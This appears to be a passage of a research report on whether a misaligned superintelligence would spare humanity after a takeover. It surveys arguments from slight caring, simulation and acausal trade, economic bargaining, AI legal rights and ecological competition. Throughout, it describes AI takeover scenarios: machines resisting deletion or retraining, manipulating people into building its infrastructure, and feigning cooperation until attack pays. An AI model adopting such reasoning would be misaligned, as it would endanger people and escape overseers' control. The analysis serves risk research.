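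*Niceness is unnatural* gives reasons not to expect human kindness to recur by accident. Kindness helped our ancestors survive and reproduce only indirectly, and there were many ways evolution could have produced something similar. Human kindness has many particular details, including the circumstances in which it fails. A very different mind with different details might have something that no human would recognise as niceness.

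Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If several unrelated accidents each made humans kinder, then kindness doesn't seem to need one special cause, and other accidents may make machines kind too. Machines learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for behaving well towards people. Humans evolved without anyone trying to make them kind to weaker creatures, but most are slightly kind to them.

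The only example available is how humans treat other species, which should make both sides less confident. That record is also mixed. People spend billions of dollars on conservation but have driven many species extinct, often without noticing. Saving those species would usually have cost much more than a billionth of what people had, though, so the record is weak evidence of how people behave when kindness costs almost nothing.

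### A share of resources or a price in galaxies

Even a machine that cared slightly about life might not give up a small share of its resources for it. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared this to shopping for fruit. If peaches and apples cost the same, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples.

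Suppose 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a month's delay loses about a third of a galaxy. A machine that reserves one ten-billionth of its resources for human survival would set aside two galaxies, which is plenty. But a machine that just adds up value will spare people only if it prefers them to a third of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars. It might prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them and still choose the stars.

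Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means being willing to give up the small share of resources, however large it is in absolute terms. He thinks this is a natural way to care, since even a fairly committed utilitarian probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader thought it was more likely a human quirk that an advanced mind would lack, because ignoring absolute amounts would damage its other abilities.

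The reader's objection works well against a machine that cares only about how matter ends up arranged, but less well against one that also has rules about how to behave. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings, and so avoid harming existing humans even though they wouldn't want to create humans if there weren't any. A machine with a firm rule of this kind wouldn't weigh people against galaxies at all, but it might drop or reinterpret the rule as it redesigned itself.

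### How slight care could go wrong

A machine's interest in people could also harm them. A machine with a slight preference about humans would try to satisfy it with few resources, and the most efficient way might not involve keeping existing humans alive. One reader mentioned plush toys, which satisfy some people's wish for a pet with much less trouble than a dog. Similarly, a machine that liked hearing humans express gratitude could run crude simulations that thanked it.

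Soares makes the related point that people, if they had the power, might preserve the environment but remove the suffering of wild animals, or adjust the landscape to suit their tastes. The result could be beautiful, but many of the original animals would be gone. A machine that "preserved" humanity in this way might replace us with something better by its own standards. Soares has also asked what a machine that wanted to satisfy everyone's preferences would do with a baby, who has not asked to grow up.

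Greenblatt estimates that scanning people's brains and running the scans on computers might take about a trillionth of the machines' resources, compared with up to a billionth for preserving Earth. Some people would be glad to live that way, but others would regard it as death, and a machine might never run the scans. Scans without bodies would not count as coexistence under the definition used here, even if they were happy, because no biological life would remain.

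A machine might also pick up a distorted goal involving people, since they feature heavily in its training. Its goal might be to maximise obedience to the law, or to create an endless supply of customers for a personal assistant. Greenblatt estimates about an 8% chance that goals like these would lead machines to kill many people, and a 4% chance that they would cause extinction. For most such goals, the machine would need to care much more than slightly, because it would be making an extra effort to change people rather than just taking what they need.

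### Simulators and distant civilisations

Someone else might give an indifferent machine a reason to spare people. According to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), the idea goes back at least to a 2007 internet forum post by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom later called a version of it "anthropic capture".

A powerful civilisation that is fond of creatures like us could run many simulations of AIs that have just taken over a planet, and reward those that spare the inhabitants. A real AI that had taken over a planet couldn't be sure that it wasn't one of the simulated ones. If it gave that a one in a thousand chance, and expected a reward worth a millionth of a universe if it was simulated, sparing people would be worth a billionth of a universe to it. That is about the amount of resources needed to keep the biosphere. An AI that didn't care about anybody could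 therefore still have a reason to spare people, as long as it took the possibility of being simulated seriously.

In another version, machines trade with aliens. The machines might keep people alive in case they later meet a civilisation that would pay for them. Or they might predict what distant civilisations want and act on it, expecting those civilisations to do the same for the machines. Philosophers call the second acausal trade, because the parties never communicate.

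Soares accepts that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But the aliens would have to want humans more than the many other things they could buy. He adds that anyone rescued this way would owe their survival to the aliens' kindness, not to the AI's reasoning. He regards the more elaborate theories of cooperation with distant minds as "mumbojumbo".

The buyers might not want what people want. One of Greenblatt's readers noted that some might prefer humans in a zoo, or a perfect frozen copy of humanity from before the takeover. A machine unsure which buyers it would meet could store scans and decide later. Greenblatt expects that some buyers would care about what the people themselves wanted, and that keeping them physically alive would take only slightly more resources. Nobody can check any of this, so it seems unwise to give these arguments much weight in either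 direction.

### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt's estimates combine most of these considerations and assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he put the chance that the AIs would kill more than 99% of people at about 50%, and the chance that they would kill everyone, if they did so, at two-thirds. He later lowered the first estimate to about 20%.

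*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 of those 25 percentage points. The paper gives an 85% chance that the machines would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, but lowers this to about 70% to allow for machines that are impatient, caught in a race, or never get round to acting on the motive.

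He became somewhat more pessimistic in the discussion that followed. He saw only a 35% chance that the machines would themselves care enough to use a ten-billionth of their resources on human survival. He thought trade had a 75% chance of giving them enough incentive, if they took distant trade seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. He also raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%. Another reader thought there was no more than a 10 to 15% chance that the machines would care even a little, for any of these reasons.

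These numbers are judgements, as Greenblatt admits, and his own have changed a lot. They also depend heavily on trade with beings that may not exist. Without that trade, the 35% he gives to the machines' own concern would leave extinction considerably more likely than his headline figure. Christiano, whose estimate is among the more hopeful, says he would worry about AI about as much whether the chance of billions of deaths was 10%, 50% or 90%.

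## Trade, dependence and deterrence between humans and superintelligence

A superintelligence that placed no value on human life might still keep people alive if their work was worth more to it than the food and land they use, or if killing them would be dangerous. Trade and deterrence have often protected weak people from strong ones, and some economists and legal scholars think they could also restrain a superintelligence.

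### Thompson's four cases

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, analyses superintelligence the way economists analyse bandits and kings. He imagines a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own and which it can either buy or steal. Thompson then weakens people's position from one case to the next and asks when the machine would still hold back.

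The table simplifies his symbols. S is what the machine gains by seizing everything, T by taking a moderate share, E by buying, and I by ignoring people and doing something else. After a seizure people produce less, so the machine can take only s. If people punish the machine, it loses P.

| Case | Machine's payoffs, best first | It holds back if | What people then get |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | S > E > −P | C < H | the market price |
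| People can move to a rival machine | S > T > s > E | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T | what is left after skimming |
| One machine rules and expects to stay | S > T > s > E | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T | what is left after tax |
| The machine has one chance to take | S > E > I > s | β ≥ I/E | the market price, in advance |

People who can punish theft, for example by fining the machine or cutting off its electricity, will do so only if the cost to them (C) is smaller than the harm they suffer from leaving the theft unpunished (H). A machine that foresees this buys the zinc if C is smaller than H and otherwise steals it. Thompson adds that people may sensibly tolerate some theft, just as societies tolerate some crime.

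In the second case the machine is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other places, and people can move part of their zinc production there. People would most like to sell their zinc. They would rather lose some of it each year than move, and would rather move than stay with a machine that takes everything. If the machine seizes everything, it gains S in the first year and only s in each later year. If it skims T each year, people stay. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the present value to the machine of one unit received next year. Skimming is then worth T / (1 − δ) in total and seizure is worth S + δs / (1 − δ), which gives the condition in the table. With S = 100, T = 50 and s = 20, the machine skims if δ is at least 0.625.

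The third case has the same condition for a different reason. People cannot leave, but they have little reason to produce more if the machine takes everything. Thompson borrows this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a ruler with a lasting claim on his subjects' output has an interest in their prosperity. A machine with backups has no natural lifespan, so Thompson expects it to be patient. It might commit to a fixed tax, because people who trusted the limit would invest more.

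In the last case the machine gets a single opportunity, so it has no future income from people to protect. People move first and can produce either a large surplus or just enough to live on. The machine would seize a surplus, so they don't produce one. It can then steal the little they have, ignore them, or pay now for zinc they will deliver later. It pays in advance only if it is patient enough, meaning that β, the present value of a unit delivered later, is at least I/E. Otherwise it leaves people alone at subsistence level. By Thompson's own payoffs, people whom the machine pays in advance do better than people it taxes, although he describes people's welfare as getting worse from case to case.

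He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot credibly punish the machine, they cannot leave, and the machine is short-sighted.

### When the land is worth more than the people

This conclusion assumes that T is larger than s, so that the machine gets less each year after a seizure than it would have collected in tax. The assumption is reasonable if the seized land lies idle or holds only impoverished people. But the machine could also clear the land and cover it with solar panels, which might yield more than the tax.

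The following numbers are this report's own, not Thompson's. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, the machine takes half, and its discount factor is 0.9. Sparing them is worth 50 / (1 − 0.9) = 500. If it seizes everything, it gets 100 once and can put the land to another use straight away. A use that yields 20 units a year is worth 200, which brings the value of seizure to 300, so the machine spares people. A use that yields 60 units a year brings it to 700, so the machine doesn't. The two choices are equal when the land yields 40. (Thompson counts later income from the second year, which would lower the totals for seizure to 280 and 640 without changing either decision.)

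At 60 units a year, greater patience makes seizure more attractive. With a discount factor of 0.99, sparing people is worth 5,000 to the machine and seizure is worth 6,100. Being free to leave doesn't help people much either, because a machine that wants the land has no reason to mind if they go, and its rivals may want their own land for the same purpose. So if people can't punish the machine, they could lose everything even if it is patient and they are free to move.

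The machine would probably raise the tax before killing anyone. If people could live and work on 25 units a year, it could take 75, which would be worth 750, more than the 700 from seizure. But it would gain by removing them once the land could yield more than 65 units a year without them. Trade protects people only while they produce more, after their own upkeep, than their space would yield without them.

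Thompson expects a patient owner to provide enslaved people with food, healthcare and education if these raise output. That may be true when workers are hard to replace. On Caribbean sugar plantations, owners often worked enslaved people to death because it was cheaper to buy more, and a machine that could build robots might face a similar choice between sustaining human workers and replacing them. His last case also assumes that the machine can't force people to produce a surplus, although real slave owners did so.

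He also briefly considers a machine that needs nothing from people but harms them with pollution or other side effects. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to offer more if the harm were greater. But being willing to pay doesn't mean they have anything the machine wants, and if they did, a machine this strong could take it.

### Comparative advantage

A machine could be better than people at every task and still gain by trading with them. This follows from David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Gains from trade depend on opportunity cost, which is the other work a producer gives up to do a task.

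Yudkowsky explains comparative advantage with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. To make 30 of each without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. In the time each country takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns per hot dog even though it is slower at making both. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries still end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

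If Sylvania were a hundred times slower at making both, the same exchange would still save it a tenth of its work, but it would need 100 hours to make a single hot dog and its people would starve. Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade, but not a living wage. The gain is calculated as if the workers would be there whether or not they earned enough to eat.

Having a comparative advantage does not guarantee that a worker's labour is worth the cost of their upkeep. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something, but most of them could no longer do enough useful work to justify the cost of hay and pasture. Yudkowsky makes the same point about land. Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded with the people there and left them their territory, but their labour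 was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land. He thinks it would be odd if Earth's inhabitants could turn a given amount of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence wanted than the superintelligence could itself.

Unlike horses, people now own land, power stations and computers, and could live on the rent even if their work became worthless. This is a good argument if machines respect property. But an indifferent machine strong enough to ignore property rights would need some other reason to respect them.

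### Which resource is scarce

Several replies hold that human work could stay valuable because the machines' own time would be too valuable to spend on it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) attribute one version to the economist Noah Smith. They imagine an AI that cares only about discovering prime numbers. It could look after its own servers, but guiding a repair robot would use computing time it could spend searching for primes. It might therefore pay people to maintain the servers, perhaps with the formula for a vaccine. Thompson makes a similar point about zinc, which a machine might leave people to mine so that it could work on nanomachines or interstellar engineering.

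The argument for trade doesn't weaken as the AI becomes more capable, because the AI then has better uses for its computing power and gives up more by spending it on ordinary chores. But the argument works only if the AI is short of something that people don't use up themselves. Salib and Goldstein think an AI short of advanced chips could pay people well, since nobody needs such chips to stay alive. If it were short of energy, however, they expect it would take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

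A superintelligent system might gain more by using the land that feeds people to power chips than by trading with them. The world has about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person. At the output Kopparapu and colleagues used for solar farms, panels on that area would supply about 10 kilowatts, enough to run five to ten leading AI chips. If each chip does about as much computing as a brain, which is within the range of Carlsmith's estimates, the system would gain from feeding a person only if that person were more useful to it than all of those chips. The comparison would be fairer if it included robots, because people can do physical work that chips alone can't.

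A shortage of chips may not last either. As long as an extra chip was worth more than the materials and power it needed, machines would have a reason to build more chip factories, until they ran short of energy or land. Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI might overcome an energy shortage by developing fusion. But fusion on Earth would add waste heat, and people need a cool planet much more than machines do.

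Salib and Goldstein also mention the Baumol effect, in which people spend a larger share of their money on whatever still takes human effort when machines make other goods very cheap. This is partly why farming and manufacturing shrank as shares of the economy in the twentieth century. The effect could keep people employed by other people, but it would make them useful to AIs only if AIs also wanted something that took human effort. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer that humans do certain jobs.

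### While machines still need people

For now, machines depend on people for nearly everything. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his book on AI, the biophysicist and philosopher Stock (2026) argues that a superintelligence would have no need to exterminate or enslave us. He imagines an AI of middling intelligence that decides to make humans its servants while letting them think the idea was theirs. It would want them to build power stations and chip factories, mine rare earths, install monitors everywhere and hand over control of their weapons. He points out that people are already doing these things, cheaply and enthusiastically. He also doubts that machines would prefer a wet planet to cold, empty space.

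Stock doesn't expect a catastrophe, but he describes how one might happen. An AI that had tired of people would wait a hundred years while they put it in charge of transport and commerce, mass-produced robots and trained them to do every human job. Then it would switch itself off without warning, and the world would stop functioning because it had come to depend on the AI.

His scenario shows that usefulness is a weak protection. Much of the work that makes people useful to machines also makes machines less dependent on people. Each robot that can repair a power line or run a mine removes one reason to keep a person who can, until the machine economy can run without people.

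Replacing human workers with robots could take decades. If yearly production of humanoid robots doubled every three years from about 17,000, factories would need almost half a century to build one for each of the world's 3.6 billion workers. If it doubled every year, they would need about 17 years. But machines could become self-sufficient much sooner, because they wouldn't need robots for the many jobs that serve only people, such as hairdressing and teaching. Even before then, the machines' dependence on humans would protect only the workers they needed and the people who fed and looked after those workers.

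During this period people would still have considerable power. Jones and Tonetti's weak links would make them safer, because workers who did the one step in chipmaking that machines couldn't do could stop production by refusing to work. But the workers could use this power only if they knew they had a reason to, and a machine that planned to dispose of them later would have a strong incentive to treat them generously until the last step was automated.

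People could also deliberately try to keep machines dependent on them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a law to stop AIs from getting better at particular tasks that people still do more efficiently. This would raise costs and slow progress in those tasks. Any company or country that broke the rule would gain an advantage, so the law would have to apply almost everywhere, and someone would have to check what the AIs were learning.

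### Legal rights as a route to peace

The main aim of Salib and Goldstein's article is to make peace more profitable than war for both sides. Under present law an AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company may delete or retrain it at will. Instrumental convergence gives a misaligned AI a reason to resist. Governments would help the company, so the AI would have a reason to disable them too. Salib and Goldstein represent this conflict with illustrative payoffs:

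| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | people 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | people 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties whose separate interests lead to a result that is worse for both.

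An agreement not to fight wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it and nobody left to sue. A legal right not to be switched off would require people to give up more as the AI's work became more valuable, so the AI would expect them to take the right away.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI could then provide a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, so both would do better by continuing to trade.

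Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would only mean more trades were needed, but if the discounting is steep enough, no number of trades is sufficient. If each trade is worth d times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. If trades happened daily, an AI could discount the future by nearly 20% a year and still prefer peace. If they happened weekly, it would prefer war at any annual rate above about 3%. The numbers are only illustrative, but their argument depends on either patience or frequent and valuable trade, much as Thompson's does.

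Even when trade is more beneficial than war, attacking first is rational if each side expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant these rights early, while AIs are too weak to demand them. This would require people to give something up and would show that they meant to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to improve or copy themselves or to keep their activities private, because these could quickly make the AIs too powerful to restrain.

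Some evidence from human societies is encouraging. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. However, neither side in these cases could do everything the other did at a fraction of the cost, as a superintelligence might. The evidence supports the claim that trade reduces violence among people of similar abilities, but it doesn't show what happens when one side no longer needs the other.

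### The need for a rough balance of power

Salib and Goldstein largely accept the most serious objection to the plan, which is that it works only while neither side can easily defeat the other. They argue that people can control a weak AI without giving it rights. A moderately powerful one has a reason to bargain, because it could win a war but might lose or suffer heavy damage. If the first system that people consider for rights is already overwhelmingly strong, they write, people would die whether or not they gave it rights.

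They nevertheless think that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach that stage. They give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the resources, so both would prefer a settlement that gave them more than that. By the same calculation, people could get something even if they would almost certainly lose. An AI with a 99% chance of winning the same war would expect 79% of the resources, so it would do better to accept any settlement that left people less than 21%.

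People's bargaining power comes from the AI's risk of losing a war and the damage the war would do. If the AI were certain to win and the war would destroy only a ten-thousandth of the resources at stake, it would concede at most that share to avoid fighting. A ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would be ample for everyone alive, but a ten-thousandth of Earth's land is only about half the size of Belgium.

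Legal rights could also help an AI become overwhelmingly strong. It might trade peacefully for years, buy computing power, and attack once it no longer needed to trade and had little to fear. Salib and Goldstein think rights would still reduce the danger on balance, because they expect a moderately powerful AI without rights to attack anyway. They also propose duties for AIs, including limits on buying weapons or political influence, and would take money or freedoms from AIs that broke the rules. But a court can punish an AI only while someone can enforce its judgments, so the duties would have to keep AIs from becoming too powerful to punish.

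Two other papers address parts of this problem. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving a superintelligence permanent ownership of its own weights, the numbers that make up its program, and of the computers it needs to exist. It argues that the system would stay loyal afterwards because peace would remain the rational choice, which is plausible only if the system would still have much to lose by fighting. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the worry that legal rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous AI. It argues that rights are compatible with a temporary shutdown after a fair legal process, and that switching off a cooperative AI in this way could be easier than overpowering one that has no rights and resists. This argument also assumes that the AI still has a reason to obey the court.

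People might keep some balance of power if they could destroy things that machines value. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI tried to seize power. Losing that production would hurt people much less than the AI, since most ordinary computing doesn't need such chips. An off-switch that only sometimes worked could also deter an attack.

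A credible threat to delay a very patient machine by just a year could make sparing people worthwhile, because the machine would lose twelve times as much from that delay as from pausing for a month to move people into shelters. But it would have a strong reason to find and disable the weapon behind the threat first, and the people who controlled that weapon would remain a danger to the machine. Once the machine had enough chip factories away from Earth, destroying those on Earth would hardly delay it.

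## Competition for resources and separate niches

A weak population can live beside a much stronger one without bargaining with it or threatening it if the two depend on different resources. Grass grows near trees, and chimpanzees have survived this long partly because few people wanted to live in their forests. Ecologists have spent about a century working out when a stronger population leaves room for a weaker one, and their results give a rough test of whether people and machines could coexist.

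### Gause's experiments

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Soviet biologist Gause described keeping two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature that eats bacteria, in the same glass tubes. He put 20 of each species into a teaspoonful of salt water and changed the water every day, always adding the same quantity of bacteria.

When *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* were grown separately, each species multiplied until it was eating all the food, and its population then stayed roughly steady at a level called its carrying capacity. When they were grown together, both multiplied for about a week. Once there was no spare food, *P. aurelia* kept multiplying and *P. caudatum* dwindled. In every experiment of this kind, one species eventually displaced the other completely.

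Gause removed a tenth of the water each day to count the organisms in it, which left some food for the survivors to compete over. *P. aurelia* multiplied about 40% faster than its competitor, so it replaced its own losses and also took part of its competitor's share. The weaker species therefore declined a little each day. This is an example of competitive exclusion, the principle that two populations limited by the same resource in the same way cannot both persist indefinitely.

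Which species was stronger depended on the conditions. The bacteria in these tubes gave off a waste product that held *P. caudatum* back. Without those bacteria, either species could win, because *P. caudatum* multiplied faster but *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better. *P. caudatum* could also survive beside a species that ate different food. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* shows it dying out beside *P. aurelia*, which ate the same floating bacteria, but surviving beside *P. bursaria*, which ate mainly yeast.

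In the first days of the mixed cultures, *P. caudatum* grew better with its rival than without it. Gause thought this was because the rival ate some of the bacteria, which had been too dense. The benefit disappeared as food ran short, and the rival then drove *P. caudatum* out. People may likewise gain a great deal from machines while resources are plentiful, but that would be little evidence of what would happen once resources were scarce.

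### How much overlap a weaker population can survive

The mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra wrote equations for this kind of competition in the 1920s and 1930s. For the weaker population they give

growth = r n (K − n − a m) / K,

where n is its size, K is its carrying capacity and r is its fastest possible growth rate per head. The size of the stronger population is m, and a is the overlap, meaning how much of the weaker population's room each unit of the stronger one takes up. If a is 1, an extra machine is as bad for people as an extra person. If a is 0, the machine doesn't affect them at all.

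Suppose the stronger population has reached its own carrying capacity, M, and only a few of the weaker are left. Then n is close to zero, and the weaker population can recover only if

a × M < K.

In one of Gause's mixtures, the carrying capacity was 105 units of volume for *P. aurelia* and 64 for *P. caudatum*. Gause calculated from these capacities that a unit of *P. aurelia* ate 0.61 times as much as a unit of *P. caudatum*. When two species eat the same food, a population of either one that fills the habitat leaves no food for the other, so any small advantage, such as faster growth, decides the outcome.

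Comparing people and machines requires a common unit, so one machine could mean whatever uses as much energy as one person. If there could be a million times as many machines as people, the overlap would have to stay below one in a million for the two to coexist. A millionth of each person's share of the world's cropland is 19 square centimetres, roughly the top of a matchbox. If each machine took that much on average, no cropland would be left.

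If the overlap is just below the limit, the weaker population survives in reduced numbers. When it hardly affects the stronger one, it settles at about K − aM, where K is the size it would reach alone, a is the overlap, and M is the size of the stronger population. If there were a million times as many machines as the number of people who could live without competition, an overlap of half a millionth would leave room for half of those people, and nine-tenths of a millionth would leave room for a tenth. A remnant could therefore survive, though a slightly higher overlap would eliminate it.

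An overlap this small is physically possible. The partial swarm that Peters designed would generate about 130 million times the power Earth absorbs from the Sun, but the heat it sent to Earth would be only about 4% of what the planet now absorbs. The overlap would be about three ten-billionths of the power generated, though the builders would give up a lot of power to achieve it.

The equations treat overlap as a constant, which it rarely is. When Gause grew *Paramecium* with the larger *Stylonychia* in an oatmeal broth, each *Stylonychia* took the place of 5.5 *Paramecium*. In a richer broth, *Stylonychia* had almost no effect on *Paramecium* and suffered badly itself. Machines could also choose how much they overlap with people by deciding where to build and what to leave alone. The condition specifies how separate people and machines would have to be, but it can't be used to predict whether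 they would be.

### The paradox of the plankton

Outside the laboratory, competing species often coexist. Gause gave the example of several species of tern, which can live in one community by using it in slightly different ways. He explained that his tubes contained a single niche, whereas nature contains many, and a species that loses in one may win in another.

Plankton are harder to explain, because many species of microscopic algae share the open water of a lake, which seems to have few separate niches. Hutchinson (1961) asked how this was possible in *The Paradox of the Plankton*. Nearly all of these species need light, carbon dioxide, nitrogen, phosphorus and many other elements. In summer the nutrients are so scarce that competition should be severe, and one species ought to outcompete the others.

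Hutchinson pointed out that competitive exclusion follows mathematically from a few assumptions, so wherever it fails, at least one of them must be false. Most critics doubted that conditions ever stay the same long enough for exclusion to happen. Ecologists have since found several ways it can fail. Changes in the weather keep shifting the advantage from one species to another. Currents divide even the open ocean into patches, and in a lake such as Tahoe a patch may last long enough for one species to do well but not to take over. In some models, competition itself makes the species' numbers rise and fall chaotically, even in constant conditions, so the outcome never settles.

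A world of many superintelligences might leave similar gaps. Different systems would specialise, get in each other's way and gain or lose ground as technology changed, and no single one could organise the whole planet for its own purposes. People could live in the places and times the machines were not using. On a much smaller scale, rare cranes winter in the strip about 4 kilometres wide between North and South Korea because neither side can use it.

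A serious weakness of the comparison is that human populations grow far more slowly than plankton. Many planktonic algae can double in about a day, so a species can recover from a bad week within another week. Human populations hardly ever grow by more than 4% a year. If a conflict between machines halved the human population in one year, recovery at that rate would take about 18 years. Fast machines would probably find and fill a gap long before people could make much use of it.

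Having more kinds of machine doesn't reduce the total pressure on people. When a population faces several stronger ones, multiply each stronger population's carrying capacity by its overlap with the weaker one. The weaker population can recover only if these products add up to less than K, its own carrying capacity. Variety among machines would help people only if it made the machines hold each other back, and a struggle between them could easily do more damage than one machine acting alone. *Co-existence in phytoplankton*, a study of algae in two reservoirs, notes that current theory doesn't regard disturbance as a substitute for niche differences, so species still have to differ in what they need or when they do well. People and machines certainly differ in this way, but both can use land and sunlight.

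### A tree line between people and machines

Bardi, who wrote his essay with the AI model Claude, thinks machines and people would end up in different places, each where conditions suit them, much as trees and grass do on a mountain. Trees usually beat grass by shading it, but above a certain height it is too cold for them to move nutrients properly between their roots and leaves. Grass is short and does well there.

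Bardi expects most machines to end up in space. A solar panel near Earth but outside the atmosphere receives 1,360 watts per square metre all the time, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. Machines would still need minerals. Earth's ores are unusually rich because its geology has concentrated them over billions of years, but getting a kilogram away from Earth takes at least 63 million joules, more than twenty times as much as getting it away from the Moon. Bardi suggests that machines could take silicon and aluminium from the Moon and iron and nickel from asteroids, and might keep a few sunny regions of Earth for materials that are rare elsewhere, perhaps copper.

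People would keep the temperate and polar regions, but these would be "mined out" because earlier generations have already used the easiest ores and machines would take most of what was left. Bardi imagines a smaller population that recycles the ruins of our cities, gets electricity from wind and underground heat, and never settles in space. These people might trade or exchange ideas with the machines. This would be a fairly full coexistence, with a living biosphere and people running their own affairs, although they would have little say over the boundary between their territory and the machines'.

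Unlike trees, which can't grow above a real tree line, machines could build on the human side of Bardi's line, as he admits, but they would get less for their effort. Animals in the same position fill the best habitat first and spread into poorer places when it becomes crowded. The line would therefore hold for as long as another panel in space was a better use of materials than another on Earth.

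If machines doubled their power use every year from what data centres used in 2025, they could grow on resources beyond Earth for about half a century. They would then need all of the Sun's output, and Earth's matter and share of sunlight would be among the few resources left to take. Biological life would also be at risk at the start, while the machines were still building their first rockets and factories on Earth.

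Bardi ends by hoping that machines would be merciful, because he thinks any superior being must be. He calls this part of the essay highly speculative, and Bostrom's argument that intelligence can serve almost any goal counts against Bardi's reasoning.

### Whether greater minds need different resources

A bolder argument is that competition would fade as machines became more capable. Ants live on organic matter, whereas people run their civilisation on oil, uranium and solar power, which ants can't use as fuel. A machine about as clever as a person might compete with people for electricity, but one as far above people as people are above ants might run on an energy source nobody has thought of. It would also find it easier to leave houses standing than to take them apart for the bricks.

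The usual reply to the idea that superintelligence would need different resources is that more powerful users of resources have so far disturbed the world more. Drilling for oil has changed it more than chopping wood did. New sources of energy have also tended to add to the old ones rather than replace them. People burned a record amount of coal in 2024, more than a century after they started using oil on a large scale. Anyone who expects superintelligence to need a quite different resource should be able to suggest one. Candidates include heat from inside the Earth, black holes and unknown physics. Heavy use of the Earth's heat would warm the surface, and nobody knows whether the others would be usable or what side effects they would have.

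Ants are a fair example of a species that survives beside a stronger one by living differently. There are an estimated 20 quadrillion of them, and together they outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined. But ants are small, breed quickly and can nest under a field or a pavement. Large animals that breed slowly and need a lot of land for food, as people do, have generally done much worse beside a stronger species.

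### What happened to other species

A well-known argument about AI is based on how humans have treated other species. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* describes it for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. According to the argument, humans dominate other animals mainly because they are better at thinking, so they would lose control of the future to anything that thinks better than they do, and AI will do so. Carlsmith sums this up by saying that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He finds the argument intuitive but "very far from airtight".

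AI Impacts also lists objections. One is that elephants are much cleverer than moths but don't obviously dominate them. This fits the ecology, because elephants and moths need few of the same resources. Another is that calculators are better than people at arithmetic but don't dominate them, so it matters which abilities a system has. The third is that humans owe their position less to individual cleverness than to culture, which lets them store knowledge and pass it on. This is probably right but not very reassuring, because AI systems can copy what they know to each other far more easily than people can.

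Humans have done the most harm to the animals most like themselves. Bardi notes that at least five human species were alive 50,000 years ago and only one remains. He thinks our ancestors crowded the others out rather than exterminating them, though researchers still debate this. Some of the others also interbred with us, and most people outside Africa have a little Neanderthal DNA. Over roughly the same period, about two-thirds of the world's large mammal genera disappeared. Hunting and a changing climate both seem to have contributed, in proportions that varied by continent.

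Most wild species have survived so far, but many in greatly reduced numbers. IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, reported in 2019 that humans had driven at least 680 vertebrate species extinct since 1500, about 1% of those known. It estimated that around a million species of all kinds were at risk. In 2018 the biologists Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that livestock make up 60% of the mass of all mammals, humans 36%, and wild mammals, including whales, only 4%. They put the mass of wild land mammals at about a seventh of what it was before the large species began to disappear.

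The livestock figure suggests that being useful helps animals become numerous, but not that they survive in their original form. There are now about 1.5 billion cattle, while the aurochs, the wild ox from which people bred them, died out in Poland in 1627. People kept the traits they wanted and changed or discarded the rest. A machine that found people useful might do the same with humanity, so the number of human-like creatures alive would be little evidence that humanity as it now exists had survived.

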